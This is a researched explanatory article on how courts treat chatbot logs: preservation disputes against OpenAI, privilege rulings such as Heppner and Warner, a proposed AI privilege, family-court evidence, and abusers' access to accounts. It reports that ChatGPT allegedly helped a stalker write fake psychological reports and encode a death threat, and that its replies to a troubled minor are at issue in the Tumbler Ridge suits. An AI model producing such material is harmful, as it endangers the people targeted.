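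This is one side's account, and large parts of the public version are blacked out. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment for *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026). The October 2025 agreement refers to separate data tables that OpenAI had created to comply with Wang's order, so the company evidently took some steps to comply, though this does not rule out that it let other logs disappear. If the publishers' account of OpenAI's search tools is true, their refusal to rely on the company's own searches looks more reasonable.

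Many of the logs that the publishers accuse OpenAI of destroying were temporary chats or chats that users had deleted. OpenAI had promised users that it would delete them. If the court punishes it for keeping that promise, other providers may stop honouring deletions as soon as someone sues them, without waiting for a court order. Users would then lose control of their chats earlier, and probably with less publicity.

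The court does not appear to have ruled on the request for penalties. In early November 2026, the copyright case was awaiting a summary judgment ruling, which could decide some or all of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### The Tumbler Ridge logs

In the lawsuits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the chats were known to be those of the shooter, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar. She killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. They allege negligence, partly over how ChatGPT responded to her. OpenAI wanted her chat logs to stay sealed, so that the parties and the judge could read them but the public could not.

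On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal court for the Northern District of California refused OpenAI's request for secrecy. American courts presume that the public may see court records, and a party that wants them kept secret must give specific, compelling reasons. Corley found that OpenAI had not done so, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She thought a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because news reports had already revealed many of the conversations.

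OpenAI had cited the Canadian police investigation and British Columbia's privacy law. Corley replied that the police had not asked for sealing and that the province opposed it. She added that no individual or organisation in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in the month or more since the parties raised the issue. This last point is not very strong, since a friend whom Van Rootselaar mentioned to ChatGPT might not know that the logs contained anything about them. In New York, two users did object, but without success.

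Corley ordered the release of the logs on December 8, with narrow redactions. The conversations about making explosives and other weapons will stay out of public view for now, and the parties have 14 days to meet about a narrower proposal for sealing them. The plaintiffs also wanted to hide possible sexual content involving a minor. Corley refused because ChatGPT's replies to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems are central to the case.

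The ruling's finding on the Stored Communications Act could matter most to other users. OpenAI argued that the Act supported keeping the logs sealed, but Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. The finding is a serious setback for the view that chats have the same statutory protection as emails, and anyone who wants a stranger's chats from OpenAI will now quote it.

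Her finding is narrow, though. She held that OpenAI had not proved its point, and another provider might prove it with a fuller argument, such as Pfefferkorn's about prompts and website forms. Other judges don't have to follow a ruling by a single district judge, and an appeals court could disagree with her. The setting was also unusual because the logs were already before the court. Corley was deciding whether the public could see them, and she had several other reasons to say yes. She did not have to decide whether a landlord with a subpoena could make OpenAI hand over a living customer's chats. Her finding also doesn't let police skip a warrant, because the warrant requirement comes mainly from the Fourth Amendment.

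## Are conversations with an AI ever privileged?

Conversations with an AI are sometimes privileged. American trial courts have protected chats that people used to prepare for a civil lawsuit, but no court appears to have treated talking to a chatbot as talking to a lawyer. Even after the landlord in the rent dispute has shown that his tenant's chats are relevant, she can still withhold any that are privileged.

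### Two kinds of protection

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. If a tenant emails her lawyer about the heating, her landlord can't demand the email, even if it would be useful to him. She can lose the privilege by showing the email to an outsider, which lawyers call waiver.

Work product is material prepared for a lawsuit. It has limited protection so that each side can plan its case without the other reading its drafts. A court can still order disclosure if the other side badly needs the material and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. But the protection is harder to waive than attorney-client privilege. Showing the material to a friend usually doesn't waive it, unless the friend is likely to pass it to the opponent.

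Neither attorney-client privilege nor work product protection would cover the woman's November message about leaving by spring, since she wasn't writing to a lawyer or preparing for a lawsuit. If the landlord's lawyer writes to her and she then asks ChatGPT what defences a tenant has, that conversation could be work product. The landlord could still ask her under oath when she decided to leave, because work product protection covers her preparation, not the facts.

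### Thirty-one documents made with Claude

Bradley Heppner, the former chairman of the financial company GWG Holdings, learned in 2025 that he was the target of a federal fraud investigation. He had lawyers but, without any suggestion from them, used Claude to prepare reports on the charges he might face and how he could respond.

FBI agents searched Heppner's home under a warrant when they arrested him in November 2025. The papers and devices they seized included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, so the government got the documents from Heppner, not Anthropic. His lawyers claimed privilege, and prosecutors agreed not to read the documents until a judge had ruled.

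Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that neither protection applied. He is a federal trial judge in Manhattan, and he announced the decision on February 10, 2026, and explained it in writing a week later. He gave three reasons for rejecting attorney-client privilege:

- Claude is not a lawyer. Rakoff wrote that this was enough by itself to defeat the claim.
- The conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected prompts and replies, used them for training and might disclose data to third parties, including government regulators. It also allowed disclosure in connection with litigation, even without a subpoena.
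- Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. His lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them, which made this a closer question. But they had not told him to do it, so the judge asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any.

The last reason is the least convincing. When prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it replied that it was not a lawyer. This answer is weak evidence of what Heppner wanted from Claude, since people often seek advice from sources that tell them to consult a professional.

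Heppner later gave the documents to his lawyers, but that did not make them privileged. He had also typed information he learned from his lawyers into Claude. In a footnote, Rakoff held that even if this information had been privileged, Heppner waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

Judge Rakoff applied the work-product rule of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. The rule protects material prepared by a lawyer or at a lawyer's request. Heppner's lawyers conceded that his reports had affected their strategy but did not reflect that strategy at the time he wrote them. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), another judge in the same federal court had protected material that a litigant prepared, without requiring a lawyer's direction. Rakoff disagreed with that decision.

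Heppner also lost an argument because of how the government got the documents. A federal criminal rule lets defendants who must give prosecutors material before trial withhold documents they made for their defence. The judge held that the rule did not apply, because agents had seized these documents under a warrant that Heppner's lawyers did not challenge. If prosecutors had needed to request the documents from him, he would have had a much better chance of withholding them.

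A jury convicted Heppner of four charges on May 7, 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503*, 2025). *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in October the court postponed his sentencing without setting a new date, and that he plans to appeal. An appeal might not settle the privilege question, because his new lawyers would have to raise it, and the Second Circuit could uphold the conviction anyway if the documents made no difference to the verdict.

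### Rulings that protected the chats

Sohyon Warner, a litigant in Michigan, was suing over alleged employment discrimination and represented herself after her lawyers withdrew. The defendants wanted all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. On the day Heppner lost, Patti (2026), in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, refused to order Warner to produce them.

The magistrate judge held that Warner's AI material was work product and that she had not waived the protection by using ChatGPT. To waive it, she would have had to disclose the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, and the judge described AI programs as "tools, not persons". He also protected the defendants' internal investigation reports from Warner, remarking that each side wanted to see the other's thinking while hiding its own.

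Patti had other reasons to refuse, which make the case a weaker precedent. The defendants had filed their request 18 days after the discovery deadline, and he thought the material was irrelevant or, at best, not worth the trouble of producing.

In the New York case, John Recchio was representing himself in a dispute over a lending company. His opponents subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and replies behind his court filings, and for any chats that mentioned them, the company or the claims. Fischer (2026), in *Assini v Hayward*, quashed the subpoena on June 4, 2026. She is a trial judge, although her Nassau County court is called the Supreme Court.

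Fischer adopted the reasoning of *Morgan v. V2X*, a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in Colorado held that a self-represented litigant can reasonably expect some privacy when using an AI tool, even knowing that a company collects the data. She did not discuss the Stored Communications Act, so her decision does not settle whether the Act covers chatbots. She also warned Recchio that his use of AI was frustrating the litigation, and that he could face sanctions if he broke the court's AI rules.

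Fischer's order probably protected too much. New York's rule covers only material prepared solely for litigation, and the person claiming the protection has to prove that it applies. The subpoena demanded every chat mentioning his opponents, which could have included conversations from before anyone expected a lawsuit. Fischer blocked the whole demand without separating those conversations from his preparation for the case.

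The day before, Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court had taken more care in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*. He privately read the ChatGPT conversations that one company had withheld, according to Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026). He protected the genuine work product but ordered the company to hand over the other pages. The company also had to identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026).

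| Case | Who used the AI | Did they have a lawyer? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | Criminal defendant | Yes, but the lawyers did not direct the use | No protection |
| *Warner*, federal court, Michigan | Employment plaintiff | No | Work product |
| *Morgan*, federal court, Colorado | Employment plaintiff | No | Work product, but he had to name the AI tool |
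| *Tate*, Texas Business Court | Company in a commercial dispute | Yes | Mostly work product |
| *Assini*, state court, New York | Defendant in a commercial dispute | No | Subpoena to OpenAI quashed |

### Which facts explain the difference?

Warner, Recchio and the plaintiff in *Morgan* represented themselves, so their chats were the closest thing to a lawyer's notes in their cases. By July 2026 several courts had reached the same conclusion about self-represented litigants, according to New England Biz Law Update (2026). But self-representation can't explain *Tate*, where the company had lawyers and still won.

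The wording of the rules explains more of the difference in protection. The federal civil rule protects material prepared by a party to the lawsuit or its representative, and the Texas rule is similar. The Second Circuit rule that Rakoff applied protects only material prepared by lawyers or at their request. It therefore doesn't protect a criminal defendant who plans his own defence, though a company doing the same in a Texas civil case is protected.

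*Heppner* may still apply to civil cases, because Rakoff rejected the reasoning in *Shih*, which was a civil case. Someone who has a lawyer but prepares alone with a chatbot could therefore lose on the same point in a civil case in his court.

The opponent's identity also matters. Warner's opponents were unlikely to see her chats unless a court ordered her to produce them. Heppner's opponent was the federal government, and Anthropic's policy specifically mentioned disclosure to government regulators, so Heppner would have had a harder argument than Warner even under the Michigan test for waiver.

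According to an article in National Law Review, the decision in *Heppner* depended on Claude's consumer privacy terms and the lack of direction from a lawyer, and changing either fact would change the legal analysis. This overstates what stricter privacy terms would achieve. With them, Heppner could have argued that the documents were private notes for his lawyers, but Claude still would not have been a lawyer.

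A client would have a stronger claim to privilege if a lawyer had told them to use the AI. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit extended attorney-client privilege to an accountant who was helping a lawyer advise a client. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have counted as their agent in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls this an invitation to lawyers. But the judge did not have to decide the point, so relying on it is risky for a client.

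No appeals court appears to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026. Meanwhile, courts have been limiting how people can use AI during a lawsuit. The court in *Morgan* barred the litigant from putting confidential material into consumer AI tools unless the provider had promised by contract not to train on it or disclose it. On December 2, a Kansas magistrate judge held that a self-represented defendant, Alan Tillman, had broken a similar order by giving OpenAI's Codex program access to Airbnb's confidential files. According to *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026), Tillman had argued that he never uploaded anything because the files stayed on his own drive.

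Expert witnesses have less protection because they must disclose the basis for their opinions. According to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026), a federal judge has held that this duty covers the prompts an expert's team used to choose which documents she reviewed, although nobody had kept a complete record of those prompts.

### Is a chatbot like email or a translator?

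Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) agree in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Heppner should have lost. They argue that he would also have lost if he had researched fraud defences on Google or asked a knowledgeable friend. They think the judge should have stopped after finding that Claude was not a lawyer, without ruling on confidentiality.

They object that Google and Microsoft have terms similar to Anthropic's for services that people use to write to their lawyers. Courts have not usually treated such terms as decisive. In 2024 the Second Circuit held that Google's terms did not end a defendant's reasonable expectation of privacy from the government in his emails. New Jersey's highest court protected emails that an employee sent her lawyer from a personal account, even though she used a work computer that her employer could monitor.

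The comparison with email doesn't support privilege for most of Heppner's documents. Google only carries an email to the lawyer it is addressed to, whereas Claude was the final recipient of Heppner's prompts.

The comparison works much better for the information he had learned from his lawyers. If that information was already privileged, the question was whether he waived the privilege by putting it into a company's software. Saving the same notes in Google Docs would probably not have waived it. The footnote on waiver is therefore the part of *Heppner* most open to challenge, and it could affect far more people than the main ruling, because many clients paste a lawyer's email into a chatbot when they don't understand the email.

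Rakoff also relied on Stein's January ruling that users disclose their chats voluntarily. Future defendants can now cite *Chatrie* to dispute that point, but *Chatrie* would not have made the search of Heppner's home illegal, because the FBI had a warrant.

Another criticism comes from Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who runs a company that makes AI for courts. They argue that telling a person a secret waives privilege because that person might repeat it or have to testify about it. Claude can't testify or decide to reveal anything, so they would treat it like a word processor. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, reply that a word processor doesn't learn from what people type, whereas an AI provider may train its next model on users' chats. Researchers have extracted personal details from GPT-2 and long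 passages of books from newer models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

That risk is probably tiny for one person's legal notes. A well-known book may appear many times in the training data, while Heppner's reports would probably have appeared once, if at all. Langan and colleagues themselves call the risk theoretical. Users can also opt out of training. A column on the legal site Verdict criticizes the judge for not examining which product and training settings Heppner had.

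Human review of chats could be a bigger problem for the comparison with email. Two ChatGPT users brought a proposed class action in September 2026, alleging that workers at outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If they prove it, a court could find that a person had read the secret, without having to decide whether software counts as a person. But users who didn't know about the reviewers could argue that they never chose to share anything with them.

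Most defences of *Heppner* rely less on the technology. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) argues that the judge applied traditional principles that don't depend on AI, and eDiscovery Today says he might have ruled the same way if no AI had been involved. Langan and colleagues add that Second Circuit precedent bound him on work product.

This is a good defence of a trial judge, but it doesn't show that the precedent is right. The Second Circuit decision they quote describes the doctrine as "now codified" in the criminal rule that Heppner tried to use, and that rule expressly mentions documents made by the defendant. If Heppner appeals, this mismatch between the precedent and the rule may be his best argument on work product. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) also found the work product part of the ruling surprising.

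Translation is a better comparison than email for some uses. A client who speaks only Spanish can talk to a lawyer through an interpreter without losing privilege. If she instead uses ChatGPT to translate her message, she is still addressing the lawyer. Curl and Kshirsagar suggest that she would lose the privilege under *Heppner*. The judge did not decide that question, but his reasoning about privacy policies would lead to that result, which is a good reason for other courts not to adopt his reasoning.

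Privilege is harder to decide when a client asks ChatGPT to translate her lawyer's letter and then asks whether she should accept the plea deal it describes. The translation helps her communicate with her lawyer, but with the second question she is seeking the chatbot's own advice. A judge could protect the letter and its translation while letting prosecutors read the rest of the conversation.

Using a human helper instead of software can be expensive. Legal interpreters charge $50 to $150 an hour, and forensic accountants $300 to $500, according to Curl and Kshirsagar. If the privilege survives only when the helper is human, it will protect clients who can afford one better than those who can't.

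### Should there be an "AI privilege"?

OpenAI's Sam Altman has argued for an "AI privilege" that would protect conversations with a chatbot much as the law protects conversations with a doctor or lawyer. No such privilege exists, and no settled legal text defines which chats it would cover or what exceptions it would have.

Congress or a state legislature could create a privilege for conversations with an AI. Federal courts can also recognise new privileges, as the Supreme Court did for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). The comparison with doctors is weaker than it sounds, because federal courts don't recognise a general doctor-patient privilege, although many states do. If Congress adopted Altman's idea for federal cases, a patient's questions to ChatGPT could have more protection in those cases than her conversations with her doctor.

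The Supreme Court made therapy conversations privileged in *Jaffee* because it thought patients would not speak openly without confidentiality. Hundreds of millions of people already confide in chatbots without a privilege, so it is hard to argue that users generally need one to talk, though some might, such as a frightened tenant or a defendant who can't afford much of a lawyer's time. The better argument for a privilege is that it would be fairer to people who confide without knowing the rules.

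Critics of *Heppner* do not necessarily support Altman's proposal. Curl and Kshirsagar doubt that a person can have an attorney-client relationship with software. McCormack and Klapper want courts to treat AI as a tool, so that people don't lose existing privileges by using it. That approach doesn't require a new privilege.

In *Against an AI Privilege*, which Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*, law professor Ira Robbins objects that recognised privileges depend on a trusting relationship between people, such as a client and a licensed professional who owes duties and can face discipline. A lawyer who sells a client's secrets can lose her licence, while an AI company can largely set its own terms for using chats. Legislators could partly answer this objection by granting the privilege only for services that accept similar duties, such as not training on the conversations and not letting staff read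 them without consent, though providers might find that version less attractive.

A privilege would also hide evidence, including evidence that helps defendants. In the staircase example, the wife's chats about her dizziness might be the best proof that she fell. Attorney-client privilege usually survives the client's death, and if an AI privilege did too, her husband might never get the chats. Attorney-client privilege also has an exception for clients who use a lawyer's services to commit a crime. A similar exception for chatbot users could let prosecutors use prompts such as the ones in the Grok case, but it wouldn't help the husband.

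A privilege for AI conversations would benefit providers as well as users. Providers would have fewer demands for records to answer, and they might be able to withhold evidence about their own products. For instance, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting might lose access to the chat logs at the centre of their case. The privilege should belong to the user, as attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, and the law could bar a provider from invoking it when someone sues over what its chatbot did.

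The scope of the privilege would be the hardest part to write. If it covered every chat, it would protect recipes and holiday plans, and a question typed into Gemini might be privileged when the same question in a Google search was not. If it covered only legal and medical advice, courts would need someone to read long conversations that move from a rash to a divorce to a tax return and decide which parts were privileged, as Dorfman did in Texas.

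Two smaller changes would fix much of what is wrong with *Heppner*. Courts or legislators could protect defendants' own preparation in criminal cases, as the civil rule already does for litigants, and establish that putting privileged information into software doesn't by itself waive the privilege. Prosecutors would lose some candid documents like Heppner's, but they could still use what people tell chatbots before expecting a case, which includes most of the chats that have mattered in criminal trials so far.

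## How are assistant records used in divorce, custody and stalking cases?

Chatbot prompts have begun to appear as evidence in family courts, but it is hard to tell how often because many of these courts sit in private. The person who submits the prompts may have copied them from a screen at home, without asking anyone for them. In a San Francisco stalking case, by contrast, a judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's chats to lawyers for his ex-girlfriend, whom the records were meant to protect.

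### ChatGPT prompts and home recordings

In 2025 an English family court received ChatGPT prompts much as courts receive internet search histories, according to Pink Tape's *Chat GPT prompts* (2025), a family law blog post. One of the parties had apparently taken screenshots of the prompt history without the user's knowledge. The post does not quote the prompts, which its author thought were open to several explanations. It also does not report how much weight the judge gave them, so the case does not show that prompts can decide the outcome.

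Assistant records could matter more when a child has an unexplained injury. Pink Tape suggests that a carer's later questions might reveal that they knew of the injury or its cause. If a father asked a chatbot about the healing time for a broken rib before any doctor had mentioned one, a judge would want to know why. Pink Tape also says that lawyers may have to start asking forensic experts to look for AI prompts when they download a phone's contents.

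English judges have dealt more fully with home recordings. *A Father v A Mother* (Howard, 2025) concerned two separated parents who each accused the other of abuse. The father had put cameras around the house. In January 2021 one of their daughters told him that her mother had kicked her, so he played back the recording. The judge watched it too and was sure the mother had kicked the girl on purpose. Another recording showed the two girls throwing rose petals to surprise their mother, who shoved one of them into a brick border.

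The father said footage from December 2022 showed the mother pushing their other daughter. Howard watched it several times and was not satisfied that it showed a push, although it did show the mother screaming at a very distressed child.

A chat history would have been weaker evidence of the kick. If the mother had typed "I kicked my daughter today", that would have been close to a confession. If the father had typed "my wife kicked our daughter", it would only have been his side of the story, though the date of the message could still be useful. Howard heard evidence in 2025 about events more than four years old, and noted that memories fade and accounts can change with retelling. A message a parent typed the same night avoids part of that problem.

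### Why family cases differ from other lawsuits

Unlike the landlord in the rent dispute, who has to ask for his tenant's chats, a husband may already have his wife's if she was signed in on the family tablet or they shared an account. He then doesn't need a subpoena, and she may not find out that he has copies until his lawyer produces them.

Divorcing spouses also owe each other much more financial information than most opponents in court do. In England, each must fully and honestly disclose their finances, including anything the other doesn't know about. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to help him convince a bank that his business is worth £600,000, then tells the divorce court that it is worth £200,000. He may have exaggerated to the bank or lied to the court. Either way, his wife's lawyer would want the conversation and any spreadsheets he uploaded.

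In a custody case, the judge also has to consider what kind of parent each person is likely to be. A mother's temper, which would be irrelevant in a dispute over rent, may matter a great deal to where her children live. Far more of a chat history is therefore relevant, including messages about drinking, exhaustion, new partners and arguments with the children.

A judge won't necessarily read all of it. In *A Father v A Mother*, Howard noted that the court should decide only the facts likely to matter to the children's arrangements. Courts also limit how many pages people can file. In *S and T (Children: Domestic Abuse)*, Samuels (2025) described a hearing where the parents brought more than 1,200 pages of documents, though the rules allowed 350. A parent who tried to add two years of chats would probably have to choose a few.

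Both parents in *S and T* admitted using AI to write parts of their documents, which cited cases that Samuels called "entirely worthless". People who prepare for court this way may also leave records of how they planned to present the other parent.

### What courts do with secret copies

English family judges can use a secret recording and still hold it against the person who made it. In *A Father v A Mother*, the mother complained that the father had recorded her without her consent, provoked her when she was exhausted, and used the recordings to blackmail her into staying. She said she had lived like "an animal kept in a cage". The father replied that the cameras were visible and that she had agreed to them. He had refused to give her access to the recordings because he thought she would delete them.

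Howard considered two earlier rulings on covert recordings and guidance that the Family Justice Council, an advisory body, issued in May 2025. The judge watched and listened to all the recordings and found the father's accounts compelling and consistent with the other evidence. But the judge thought the father was less able to imagine what living with so many cameras had been like for his children.

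The recording counted more heavily against the father in *S and T*. He had hidden a device under the sofa to record the mother with the children, and threatened to report her to social services. In 2024 Samuels found that this was part of a pattern of coercive and controlling behaviour. The mother later made secret recordings of her own, including a recording of the children to confirm that their father had taken them to a particular restaurant.

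The threat and the content of the recordings both help explain why the two fathers fared differently. Violence against a child is a better reason to keep a recording than ordinary family life is. A parent who screenshots one message in which the other parent admits hitting a child would probably be in a stronger position than one who reads every chat for months looking for something useful.

How someone got the copy also matters. A husband who guesses his wife's password may commit a crime under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, while one who finds her chat open on the family tablet probably has a better defence. In *Imerman v Tchenguiz* (2010), a divorcing woman's brothers had copied her husband's files from an office computer system. The Court of Appeal held that spouses can have secrets from each other and that her side had to return the files. But it also accepted that family judges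 can choose whether to admit unlawfully obtained evidence.

American law treats live conversations differently from stored chats. The federal Wiretap Act generally forbids secretly recording a conversation unless a participant consents, and California requires everyone's consent when the conversation is confidential. If a man leaves a recorder running while his wife talks to her sister, federal law normally keeps the recording out of court. Breaking into an account to read stored chats may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law, or the Stored Communications Act, if that Act covers chatbots. But neither Act automatically excludes the evidence, so a judge might admit a husband's screenshot of his wife's chat and leave her to take separate action over how he got it.

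Even a lawful screenshot can mislead by leaving things out. In *A Father v A Mother*, the mother first filed a version of some messages that differed from the complete set she produced after the court told her to. A judge who sees one alarming prompt can likewise ask for the rest of the conversation.

### What lawyers predict

Much of the published advice about chatbots and divorce relies on *Heppner*, the criminal case in which Judge Rakoff refused to protect a defendant's documents. Dentons' *What Happens When You Ask AI About Your Divorce?* applies the ruling to four invented clients. One asks an AI how to handle her ex's past drug use in a custody hearing, and another uses one to look for hidden assets. Ward and Smith's *Your Divorce Attorney Wants You to Stop Using ChatGPT* predicts that lawyers will ask about AI use in depositions and demand "all communications with AI-based tools".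 Neither firm cites a family court decision.

These predictions are plausible, since lawyers already make such demands in other civil cases. But Ward and Smith overstate *Heppner* by calling it a clear ruling that conversations with public chatbots cannot be protected. Several courts have protected people's preparation for civil cases, which include divorces, and one did so by quashing a subpoena to OpenAI much like the one the firm expects. Dentons' warning against pasting in a lawyer's advice has better support, because Rakoff did address that, although his reasoning is open to challenge.

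Privilege would not protect many of the most damaging messages anyway, such as a father's message telling Gemini that he was drunk when he drove the children home.

The Dentons article warns that an abusive husband who can open his wife's device can read her plan to leave him before any court is involved. *Using AI in family law*, official advice from Legal Aid New South Wales in Australia, tells people who use chatbots in their cases to turn off chat history if they can. That leaves less for a husband to find. But someone who already expects a court case should get legal advice before deleting old chats, because she may have a duty to keep them.

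### Reading a parent's late-night messages

Suppose Nadia and Mark have separated, and an English judge must decide how their six-year-old son, Leo, will divide his time between them. Late one night, Nadia tells ChatGPT that she screamed at Leo and threw his tablet at the wall. Mark finds the message on a laptop they used to share and gives the court a screenshot. The judge then asks for the rest of the conversation and other messages about Leo.

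| Nadia's message | Against her | For her | What could help the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I screamed at Leo and threw his tablet at the wall" | She admits frightening him and throwing something | She was honest about it the same night | Where Leo was standing, and whether it happened again |
| "Maybe he'd be better off with his dad" | She doubts that she can look after him | She was exhausted and ashamed | What she says by daylight, and how Leo is doing at school |
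| "How do I say sorry without making him think it was his fault?" | She knew she had hurt him | She was thinking about how he felt | Whether she apologised or got help |
| "How do I make a judge see that Mark is dangerous?" | She may be inventing a case against him | She may be afraid and not know how to explain it | Police records, injuries, messages from Mark |

The first message is the strongest evidence against Nadia, because it describes something she did. The second describes a feeling that plenty of good parents have had at 1:40 in the morning. The fourth is from May, after Mark had applied to the court, so she might be able to withhold it as preparation for the case. If the judge sees it, it will not show whether Mark is dangerous.

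Nadia could help her case by telling the court about the tablet before Mark produces his screenshot. The chat will then support her account and suggest that she can recognise her own mistakes. In *M v F (Children: Treatment of Expert Evidence)*, Rowbotham (2025) found a mother "very candid" partly because she didn't claim to be a perfect parent and readily accepted that things at home could be difficult. If Nadia denies throwing the tablet, she will have to explain the lie as well as what she did.

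But candour doesn't make the behaviour harmless. The mother in *A Father v A Mother* explained that she had been sleep-deprived and at breaking point, but the judge still described her as "completely out of control" in some of the footage. If Nadia's history contains ten messages like the first one, her regret will look less important than her failure to stop.

People can also exaggerate in messages they type in anger. In *M v F*, the couple's son messaged his father that his mother was dragging him around the house. He later apologised, and told a school worker that he knew the message would get a reaction. Rowbotham concluded that the mother had probably handled the boy physically at times to get him out to school, but had not assaulted him. Similarly, Nadia might have written "threw" about a tablet that she slammed down on a table. The judge would have to ask her what happened, and perhaps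 check the wall for damage.

The court would examine Mark's behaviour too, and his own chats could be relevant for the same reasons as Nadia's. The father in *M v F* showed the court his son's angry message without his own reply, and Rowbotham pointed out that the reply might have shown whether the father could respond well. If Mark had the apology message and left it out, the judge might decide that he cared more about winning than about Leo.

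ChatGPT's replies should count for very little, whichever parent they favour. In *M v F*, the father relied on a letter from his therapist, who thought he was not abusive. Rowbotham ignored her opinion, because deciding whether someone has committed abuse is a job for the court. The father had also started the therapy without giving the therapist a copy of the findings against him. A chatbot's replies about Mark deserve no more weight than that letter if they are based only on Nadia's description of her marriage.

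### A stalking victim who needed the chats

A woman using the name Jane Doe in court sued OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 because she was afraid of her ex-boyfriend. Her account appears in an emergency request from her lawyers, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026). No court had tested her allegations at that point.

Doe says that after months of heavy ChatGPT use, her ex came to believe he had cured sleep apnea. He used the chatbot to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues. He also left threatening voicemails and used ChatGPT to encode a death threat that he sent to her family.

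OpenAI's safety system had banned him in August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", but the company soon restored his account. The complaint, published by Reason (2026), alleges that an employee reviewed the account and called the ban a mistake, even though the chats named people he was stalking. In November, Doe reported him to OpenAI. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and that she heard nothing more.

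In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies, including making a bomb threat and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but the state took too long to move him there from jail. A court released him on April 8.

Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI that day to ban him, warn other possible victims and the police, tell Doe if he tried to get back in, and give her his full chat logs. She had reason to fear what was in them, because he had shared a screenshot showing a conversation titled "Violence list expansion". According to Edelson PC, she needed the logs to find out what he was planning, decide whether to hire private security, and support a request for another protective order. They would also help her prove that OpenAI had been negligent. OpenAI agreed to suspend his account and take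 steps to stop him from opening new ones, but did not commit to the rest.

On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's legal team copies of the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation. That appears to conflict with Doe's statement that she made a report in November. It is unclear whether the company met the April 17 deadline or what the court decided in May.

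Doe had a much better reason to see someone else's chats than most litigants do. If her ex had written in them where and when he meant to attack her, reading them could have saved her life. She could hardly ask him for them, and the criminal case that might have revealed them had just ended. Police could still have sought a warrant, and OpenAI could have alerted them voluntarily in an emergency, but Doe had already spent months waiting for other people to act.

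The order is a weak precedent, though. It was a temporary measure issued at an emergency hearing four days after she sued. The ex-boyfriend was not a defendant, so the main opponent in court was OpenAI, which had its own reasons to resist. Bloomberg Government's report does not mention the Stored Communications Act. If the Act covers ChatGPT, the Act's emergency exception would not have helped Doe, because it only allows disclosure to the government.

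A stalker could also try the same route by claiming to be the victim. In *S and T*, the father, whom the court had found abusive, accused the mother of stalking him near a restaurant and asked for a protective order against her, which Samuels refused. If a man like that sued a chatbot company and got his ex's logs based on his own accusation, he might learn where she had moved and who was helping her.

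Doe had evidence beyond her accusation, including the voicemails, an earlier emergency protective order and her ex's arrest. In a case with weaker evidence, a judge could read the logs privately first and release only the threats. That would take longer, but the judge could have the most recent conversations checked the same day.

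## How do abusive partners get at assistant records?

Abusive partners mostly read assistant records through a device or account they can already open. They rarely need technical skill, and they don't need a court order. Researchers have documented this well for phones and fairly well for smart speakers. The evidence for chatbot histories is thin, and most claims about the risk are inferred from research on phones and smart speakers.

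### An attacker who knows the password

Ordinary account security is designed to keep out strangers. It relies on information that a stranger wouldn't have, such as a password or the name of the user's first pet, but a long-term partner may know the answer to a security question like that.

The 2018 paper *A Stalker's Paradise*, by Freed, Palmer and colleagues, draws on 11 focus groups with 39 survivors of partner violence in New York City and interviews with 50 professionals who help survivors, including case workers, lawyers and police officers. It calls the abusive partner a "UI-bound adversary", where UI stands for user interface. He is signed in to the account or holding the unlocked phone, and he does harm through the same screens and menus as any other user.

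Abusers gained this access in several ways. Twenty participants described abusers who had bought the victim's device, and 27 said that abusers controlled victims' accounts, often because the couple shared a family phone plan. One woman could not get the phone company to put her number in her own name, because her husband had registered it in his. Twenty-eight participants said victims had shared passwords to show trust while the relationship was good. Later, abusers could turn to threats such as "give me your password or get out of my house". At least 16 described abusers who went through a device when the victim wasn't looking.

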